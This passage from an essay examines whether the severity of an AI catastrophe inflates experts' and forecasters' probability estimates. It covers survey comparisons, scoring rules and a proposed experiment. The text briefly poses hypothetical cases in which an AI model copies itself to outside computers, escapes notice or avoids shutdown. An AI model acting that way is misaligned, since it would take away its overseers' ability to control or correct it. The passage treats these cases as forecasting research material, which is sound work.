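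*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a more recent survey, conducted in May and June 2026. It was the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly questions AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. When the panel was asked about a much smaller disaster by 2050, this time the superforecasters gave a higher estimate than the experts.

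The table compares median estimates from the three projects. All except those in the first row are for 2100.

| Outcome | Experts or concerned group | Superforecasters or sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage (2026 panel) | 62% | 70% | 0.9 |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity (tournament) | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI causes extinction (tournament) | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
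| AI kills more than 60% of humanity (collaboration) | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe (collaboration) | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |

### Why severity would have to affect the groups differently

Extinction would be equally bad for superforecasters and safety researchers, so severity can explain the gap between their estimates only if it raises one group's estimates more than the other's. The asymmetric-loss account suggests why it might. A safety researcher who underestimates the danger may fail to prevent it, while a superforecaster's reputation suffers equally from errors in either direction.

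If severity explains the disagreement, the groups should disagree more as the outcome gets worse, and the ratio between their estimates does rise with severity in both the tournament and the collaboration. But each row is about a different event, and the groups may disagree about how likely one event is to lead to another. The concerned group's estimate for an existential catastrophe is 63% of its estimate for the death of most of humanity, while the sceptics' estimate is 12% of theirs. The sceptics may think that an AI system would struggle to kill people in remote places, or that society would respond in time. Someone who believes this should give a much lower estimate for extinction than for mass death, whether or not severity affects their judgment.

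Estimates also differed widely within each group. The sceptics' final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a 20,000-fold difference between people considering the same outcome.

### People who work on preventing the disaster

Safety researchers may have personal reasons to believe that AI is very dangerous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration argued that these researchers could be some of the most important people in history if they are right. A superforecaster has much less to lose by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

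If this were the main cause, people should give especially high estimates only for the danger they work on. In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear weapons. A general susceptibility to severity would produce this correlation, but so would a belief that civilisation is fragile, or a habit of writing 1% rather than 0.01% for anything "very unlikely".

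Better evidence of bias comes from the tournament's long-range questions. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts for AI risk would be. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

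The long time horizon of the questions is a plausible explanation for the disagreement, but it's hard to separate from severity, because the long-range questions were also about the worst outcomes. Disagreement about the speed of progress could produce the same pattern even if severity had no effect. Suppose one forecaster expects some measure of AI ability to double every year, and another expects it to double every two years. Their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.4 after one year and by a factor of 32 after ten. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger makes a similar point, that it is hard to tell a flat line from the start of an exponential curve.

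Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. This could mean that worried people spend time with others who agree with them, and so misjudge how common their views are. But predicting other people's answers well doesn't require knowing more about AI. If most participants give low estimates, anyone who gives a low estimate and assumes others agree will score well.

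The AI experts became less worried during the tournament. In the first, private forecasts, they put the probability of extinction from AI at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. The final figures were 3% and 0.38%. Severity could have inflated the experts' first estimates, and discussion could then have corrected them. Karger also mentions a simpler possibility, that news of greater attention to AI safety had reassured the experts. In the collaboration, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave policy responses to AI as the reason.

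### Sceptics who may be dismissing the danger

The collaboration gives little evidence that the sceptics were dismissing AI risk because it sounds absurd. If they were, we would expect them to spend little time on the arguments and to doubt that very capable AI is possible. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics also put a 90% chance on AI surpassing human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, compared with 88% for the concerned group.

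Many sceptics considered even their own estimates worryingly high, so a low estimate from them does not mean that they found the danger ridiculous. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that the policy response to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should be the same as to a 25% chance.

However, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which resembles normalcy bias. This assumption is often a good one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examined 38 of the tournament's questions whose answers are now known, and found that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

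The assumption worked badly for AI. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while domain experts had given them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

To estimate how much this should raise our trust in the experts, we can divide their probability for each result by the superforecasters'. The four ratios are 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7, which multiply to about 65, so if the results were independent, they would favour the experts' expectations by 65 to 1. But all four depend on the same surprise, that AI improved faster than most people expected, so the evidence may be closer to 3 to 1. The results also concern what AI can do, and a person could predict that perfectly and still be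 wrong about whether AI will kill anyone.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. Accuracy on these questions also didn't correlate with people's estimates of long-term risk. We therefore can't use the forecasters' records so far to decide which group to believe about extinction.

### Worried people who join the field

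Selection could produce a gap between AI safety researchers and AI researchers as a whole without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 900 of 1,000 AI researchers put the chance of disaster at 1% and the other 100 put it at 20%. If half of the 100 and 2% of the 900 go into AI safety, that field will have 50 people who say 20% and 18 who say 1%. The median estimate will be 20% in AI safety and 1% among all 1,000 researchers.

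Selection of this kind probably affected the tournament. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. But selection can also work in the other direction. Karger says the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks were not serious, which may have left a more worried group of superforecasters than usual.

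Selection is also hard to separate from knowledge. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% knew at least fairly well what instrumental convergence was, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things such as self-preservation. People who knew this idea better were less likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" (a correlation of −0.23). Similarly, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

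Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. If so, sceptics should become more worried as they learn more. But the correlation between familiarity and worry may also arise because worried people read more about AI safety. Safety researchers, who know AI safety terms from their work, may account for much of it. Their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, so the survey probably included only seven of them. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and they rated their agreement with statements rather than giving probabilities.

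Each expert also read one of four short texts, including a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a news article that did not mention extinction. None of the texts clearly changed the experts' views. If a frightening description easily made experts more worried, the vivid scenario should have had a larger effect than the news article. But with 87 people divided among four texts, Field could have missed a modest effect.

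### Different expectations about AI

The groups in the collaboration disagreed about much more than the probability of disaster, including when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. This event need not be bad, so a severity effect cannot easily explain the 405-year difference.

The groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including very low human well-being and the loss of half the population. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the whole period, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, so timing could explain a large part of the gap. To reach their 0.12% for an existential catastrophe, the sceptics would also need to think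 that most of the bad outcomes would stop short of extinction or permanent collapse. But severity could also explain why the estimates were closer, because the wider set includes less severe outcomes, for which the concerned group's estimates would be less inflated than for extinction.

The 2026 panel provides cleaner evidence that estimates depend on how capable experts expect AI to become. The experts estimated the probability of the same catastrophe in two scenarios, so its severity did not change. Their median estimate for 2100 was five times higher if AI could match or surpass the best humans by 2030 than if it remained a capable assistant. Two people who agreed about the risk in each scenario could therefore give quite different overall estimates if they disagreed about which scenario was more likely.

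Experts may simply expect faster change in general. In the tournament, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Cheaper hydrogen would be good news, so experts seem to overestimate some welcome changes too, whereas a severity effect would raise their estimates only for bad outcomes.

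Short-term expectations explain less of the disagreement. Participants in the collaboration looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the groups' views closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The concerned group placed more trust in arguments with many steps, and it noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. People who disagree about what counts as good evidence can still differ widely after hearing the same arguments.

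### How much of the gap severity could explain

As with the public's estimates, the answer depends on whether severity adds to an estimate or multiplies it. If it adds the 3.3 percentage points from the orchard studies, that would account for the whole 2.6-point tournament gap for extinction from AI, but only a sixth of the 20-point gap in the collaboration. If it multiplies estimates, the best guide is the orchard grid with the fewest bad trees, where 3.3 points would be an increase of about a quarter. Raising the superforecasters' 0.38% by a quarter gives only 0.48%, which leaves nearly all of the tournament gap unexplained.

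Guarding against underestimates could have a much larger effect when people are very unsure. Suppose a researcher thinks the right figure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, and that each doubling within this range is equally likely to contain it. If overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, the formula for asymmetric loss gives 1.4%. If underestimates are nine times as bad, it gives 11.8%, more than eight times as high. The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by about the same ratio in their estimates of extinction from AI. The 167-fold gap in the collaboration would require the concerned participants to answer near the top of this range and the sceptics near the bottom.

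Severity probably explains a minor part of the disagreement. The groups also disagree on questions that don't involve terrible outcomes, such as how soon AI would pass a test, and the researchers deliberately recruited people at the extremes for the collaboration. But no study has measured how bad each group thinks an underestimate would be, so this is a judgment, and severity could explain more.

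AI could be dangerous even if experts exaggerate the risk. If the tournament's experts had tripled their estimates as a precaution, their unbiased figure for extinction from AI would be 1%, a level that one of the sceptics called a high risk. The truth may also lie outside the range between the two groups' estimates because, as Karger told 80,000 Hours, both could be wrong in the same direction.

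## Ways of asking that separate probability from severity

To reduce the influence of severity on people's probability estimates for an AI disaster, researchers can change the question, the people who answer it, or the reward for a good answer. Each method addresses a different source of error and leaves others.

### Varying the consequences or hiding them

The most direct test is to vary only the consequences of an event, as in the orchard experiments. This measures the effect only across a group. Someone who says 16% after reading about poisoned apples might have said 16% for sour ones too, so the test can't show how to correct an individual's estimate. The consequences can also be evidence about the probability, as when an engineer assumes that builders make dams stronger upstream of towns.

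A second method is to keep the stakes from the people who estimate the probability. One engineer could get photographs of the cracks and records of the water level without learning where the dam is. Another could estimate the damage if it failed, and the town could multiply the two figures. Fear, caution and wishful thinking about the town can't affect the first engineer's estimate if she doesn't know it exists. She may still guess that it does, for example if the inspection is unusually thorough. She also loses any evidence the location provides, such as the standard the dam was built to, so the file should state that standard without giving the reason for it.

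Anyone estimating the chance of extinction knows the stakes, but researchers can partly hide them by splitting the path to extinction into steps and asking different people about each one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends conditional trees, diagrams in which forecasters judge the probability of each event given the events before it. The trees are mainly meant to find informative short-term questions and to spare people from judging tiny probabilities directly, but they would also allow this partial blinding.

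For example, one group might put a 10% chance on an AI model copying itself to an outside computer, and another might put a 20% chance on the company failing to notice such a copy within a week. Neither group needs to hear about extinction. If a third group puts a 5% chance on an unnoticed copy eventually killing everyone, the chance of extinction by this route is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1%. The third group still knows the stakes, and if severity leads them to say 10% instead of 5%, the final figure doubles to 0.2%.

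### Giving caution its own question

An engineer might exaggerate the chance that a dam will fail in order to get it repaired. She has less reason to do so if she can recommend the repair directly. The town could ask "What is the chance that the dam will fail within ten years?" and then "Should we repair it this year?" She can answer "5%" and "yes". She needs to know about the second question before she answers the first, or she may still exaggerate the probability to get the dam repaired.

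The first question should ask for the probability as a number. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers do the reverse. A listener who is told of a dam that "there is a real possibility of failure" may take this mainly as advice to repair it.

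Asking about severity separately doesn't always keep it from affecting the probability. The weather forecasters in Southeast Asia had a separate scale for severity, and many still chose higher likelihoods for severe impacts, possibly because their chart had no separate place for advice. A forecaster who wanted a stronger warning could still get one by raising the likelihood. But people who exaggerate without noticing may not stop when they have another way to express caution. A separate question also can't help if severity has already changed what someone believes about the probability.

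Some researchers want to build caution into forecasts of existential risk by treating an underestimate as a worse error than an overestimate. Karger and colleagues think this would damage forecasters' credibility. They want forecasts to be unbiased, and policymakers to allow for the greater harm of an underestimate when they use them. If officials ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should teach them why small risks matter instead of raising the numbers. If the numbers are raised, readers can't tell how much caution a forecast already contains.

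### Asking for an outcome and its complement

The chance that a dam fails and the chance that it holds must add up to 100%. If one group is asked about failure and averages 12%, and a similar group is asked about holding and averages 95%, the total is 107%, so at least one average is wrong. This check doesn't require anyone to know the true probability, which makes it attractive for questions about AI.

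Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, used it on 16 language models. They wrote 60 scenarios about matters such as exams, business and health, and asked each model separately for the probability of the good outcome and of the bad one. Their score, which they call Skew, is

Skew = good − (100 − bad),

where "good" and "bad" are the two answers in percent. They call a model optimistic if its average score is above zero and pessimistic if it is below. By this measure 14 models were optimistic, with scores from 4.2 to 16.6, and two were pessimistic: Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7).

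These labels are misleading. The formula simplifies to good + bad − 100, so swapping the two answers doesn't change the score, as these invented answers show.

| Chance of success | Chance of failure | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0 |
| 70% | 50% | +20 |
| 50% | 70% | +20 |
| 40% | 45% | −15 |

A model that overestimates failure gets the same "optimistic" score as one that overestimates success. A model that always gives success a high probability scores zero as long as its answers add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama partly acknowledge this. GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 13.1, gave high figures for both good and bad outcomes, and they call this joint inflation, not directional optimism. The benchmark therefore shows that the models' answers are inconsistent, but not that most of the models overestimate the probability of good outcomes.

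When a scenario stated the base rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, every model repeated it and the inconsistency disappeared. The inconsistency evidently arises when the models have to work out a probability rather than report one they have read. A warning about optimism helped only a little, lowering GPT-5.4's average estimate by 3.6 points, about a third of its Skew of 10.

The check has the same limit with people. If severity raises someone's estimate of failure from 5% to 8%, and they put the chance of holding at 92%, their answers add up to 100% and the check does not reveal the effect. It is more useful when the consequences are also varied. If putting a town below a dam makes people think the dam is more likely to fail, they should also give a lower chance that it will hold. If the town merely leads them to give higher numbers, both estimates should rise.

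### Asking about disasters of increasing size

A disaster that kills everyone also kills more than 10% of humanity, so extinction can't be more probable than the death of more than 10%. Someone who gives 5% for extinction and 3% for the death of more than 10% has made a mistake, and researchers can point it out and let them revise. Such mistakes are common. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study in which people judged a combination of events more probable than one of its parts in 58.5% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.

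Correctly ordered answers can still be far too high. Suppose severity raises a person's estimate of the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity from 1% to 4%, and their estimate of the chance that it kills everyone from 0.1% to 3%. They still rate extinction as less likely, but their estimate for it is 30 times what it was. It might expose the problem to ask how likely it is that everyone would die if AI did kill more than 10% of humanity. The two estimates imply 75%, so if the person says 10%, at least one of the three answers has to change, although the check can't show which.

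Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In one of Jhang's experiments, language models estimated the probabilities of three options that covered every possibility. Asking for all three estimates together and scaling them to add up to 100% reduced one measure of error but did not clearly improve accuracy. In another experiment, asking models to attach weights to several estimates raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points.

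### Scales for small probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute's public surveys showed that changing the answer format and adding examples can enormously shift estimates of the probability of extinction. A good scale should let people express very small probabilities without encouraging them to do so. This is difficult because people with no firm opinion may drift towards the middle of whichever scale they are given. The middle is 50% on a percentage slider, but about 1 in 45,000 on a scale that runs from 1 in 2 to 1 in a billion with equal space for each factor of ten.

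Examples can help people understand what 1 in 10,000 means, but a list of mostly rare events suggests that the event being judged is also rare. Researchers could spread the examples evenly over the scale and give different participants different lists. If the estimates vary with the lists, the participants probably have no stable figure in mind. The comparison won't show which list produces better estimates.

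Researchers can also fix the probability and ask for the size of the outcome. Karger and colleagues recommend a tool of this kind. A question might read, "There is a 1% chance that AI will kill more than ___ people by 2100." Someone who writes "2 million" implies that extinction is less than 1% likely, without having to choose a small probability. But the researcher still has to choose the 1%, and that choice may influence people too.

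Eyting and Schmidt (2019) ask people for several guesses about the same quantity instead of probabilities, and pay them for accuracy. The spread of the guesses partly shows how likely people consider different values. This could work well for next year's road deaths, but a handful of guesses would give little information about an outcome with a 1 in 1,000 chance.

### Paying for accuracy

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, a penalty based on the squared distance between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster states a probability p, the penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. A forecaster whose credence is q expects a penalty of

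q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the answer. The second is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by stating exactly what she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

The incentive is very weak for small probabilities. If the penalty is multiplied by $100, an engineer who believes 5% and says 10% loses an extra 25 cents on average. One who believes 0.1% and says 1% loses less than a cent. Karger and colleagues therefore prefer a logarithmic rule, in which the penalty is −ln of the probability given to what actually happened. For someone who believes 0.1%, the expected extra penalty for saying 1% is about 0.03% of the expected extra penalty for saying 50% under the Brier score, and about 1% of it under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster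 who assigns zero to something that then happens, so a real payment scheme has to cap the penalty.

Payment can discourage deliberate exaggeration, but it doesn't correct honest mistakes. It also works properly only if the forecaster has no other stake in the event, a requirement Kadane and colleagues call the no-stakes condition. Under that condition, paying people in lottery tickets reveals their credences even if they dislike risk. Scoring rules also require the payments to be very small. Everyone has a stake in human extinction, so the condition fails for the question that matters most here.

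Extinction poses a more basic problem because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A forecaster who believes extinction has probability q but reports p can be penalized only if humanity survives, so her expected penalty is (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p is zero, whatever she believes, so paying people for accurate forecasts of extinction would reward them for calling it impossible. Researchers can pay for forecasts of earlier events, such as whether a model will pass a dangerous test by 2028, but they still can't score forecasts of whether extinction would follow.

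### Scoring people on other people's answers

Reciprocal scoring gets around this by rewarding forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. Researchers can check the predictions within days, even if the question concerns 2100. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review, classes it as a group version of output agreement, in which people earn a reward for giving the same answer as someone else.

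In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about three and a half weeks ahead. One group could win $100 for being close to the actual outcomes (ordinary scoring), another could win it for being close to superforecasters' forecasts (reciprocal scoring), and a third received prizes at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, with median errors of −0.53 and −0.52 on a scale where lower is better, and both did better than the third (−0.34). On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61).

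None of these questions concerned a catastrophe, and forecasters may expect one another to be biased about catastrophes. In the researchers' mathematical model, people care about both the truth and the prize. Their best answer is an average of their own estimate, weighted by how much they care about the truth, and the answer they expect from others, weighted by how much they care about the prize. Someone who thinks the probability is 1%, expects others to say 5%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth should answer (1 + 4 × 5)/5, or 4.2%.

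To address this, the researchers recruit forecasters with strong track records, so that each expects the others to answer well, but no forecaster has a track record on extinction. If the severity of an outcome inflates most forecasters' estimates, each forecaster will score well by predicting those inflated estimates. Reciprocal scoring can therefore discourage one person from exaggerating, but it can't correct a bias that the group shares.

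### The dispute over the expert panel

Questions about other people's answers are also easy to misreport. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. They asked experts what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the report originally presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

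A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal then distinguished three questions. The panel had estimated what share of its members would choose "rapid" progress. A footnote described the estimate as the probability that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice, and the main text reported it as the probability of rapid progress itself.

The answers can differ a lot. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that 85% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it does not. The share she should expect is

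0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

Under the same assumptions, an expert who predicts a share of 23% thinks rapid progress is only about 5% likely. But nobody can convert the panel's answers this way, because some members probably answered the simpler question, as one superforecaster on the panel said he had.

The institute corrected the wording, and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended the question itself because people may disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, while a panel vote gives a definite result to score. They also noted that their main findings did not depend on it. titotal accepted that this was one of 18 questions and suggested asking experts for both their own probability and a prediction that researchers can score. Asking for both seems best for questions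 about disaster too, since the scored answer alone can't show what the expert believes.

### A design for a question about AI

One experiment could combine several of these methods. Every participant would see a picture of 2,000 small squares, some blue and the rest grey, and read the following text with one of the two bracketed endings.

> An AI company gave a new model 2,000 practice tasks on a closed network. Each square is one task. In the blue squares, the model copied itself to another computer. Tomorrow the company will pick one of these tasks at random and run it with the internet connected. The model will behave exactly as it did in practice. The company made this plan before anyone knew what a copy could do, and it can still cancel. Engineers have now found that a copy on the internet would [stop working within an hour and harm nobody / spread to other computers and eventually kill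 everyone on Earth].
>
> What is the chance that the model will copy itself during tomorrow's task? Give any number from 0% to 100%. You may use decimals.

The right answer is the share of blue squares, whichever ending participants read. Without the sentence about the plan, participants might assume that a company would only run a deadly model if it had good reason to think it safe. After giving their estimates, participants would say whether the company should cancel, how bad a copy would be, and whether they found the engineers' conclusion believable, since some people may dismiss the deadly ending as absurd.

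Each person would answer for three pictures, in which 1%, 5% and 20% of the squares are blue, respectively. This would help show whether severity adds a fixed amount to an estimate or multiplies it. Adding 3.3 points would raise 1% to 4.3%, while increasing it by a quarter would raise it only to 1.25%.

The number of participants depends on how much of the variation in people's average estimates severity explains. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups at the usual .05 level, the total is roughly

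N = 7.85 × (1 − η²)/η²,

where η² is partial eta squared. Values of .04 and .02, as in the second and third orchard studies, require about 190 and 390 people. Since the orchard studies excluded many participants, the researchers should recruit about 500 and fix the rules for exclusion in advance.

A larger version of the experiment could test whether giving people a separate way to express caution reduces the severity effect. Before giving an estimate, half the participants in each group would read that they will next decide whether the company should cancel, and that they should save any caution for that decision. If this removes the gap between the estimates for the two endings, people were probably adjusting their answers and not their beliefs. Detecting the change would take about four times as many people, or roughly 1,550 for the smaller effect.

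Real forecasts of AI disaster don't come with a picture that contains the answer, so researchers could repeat the experiment with a written summary of the model's test results instead. People's estimates would then vary much more. If they varied as much as AI researchers' estimates of extinction do, the experiment would need about 1,500 people to detect a 3.3-point gap between the two endings, even without the question about caution.
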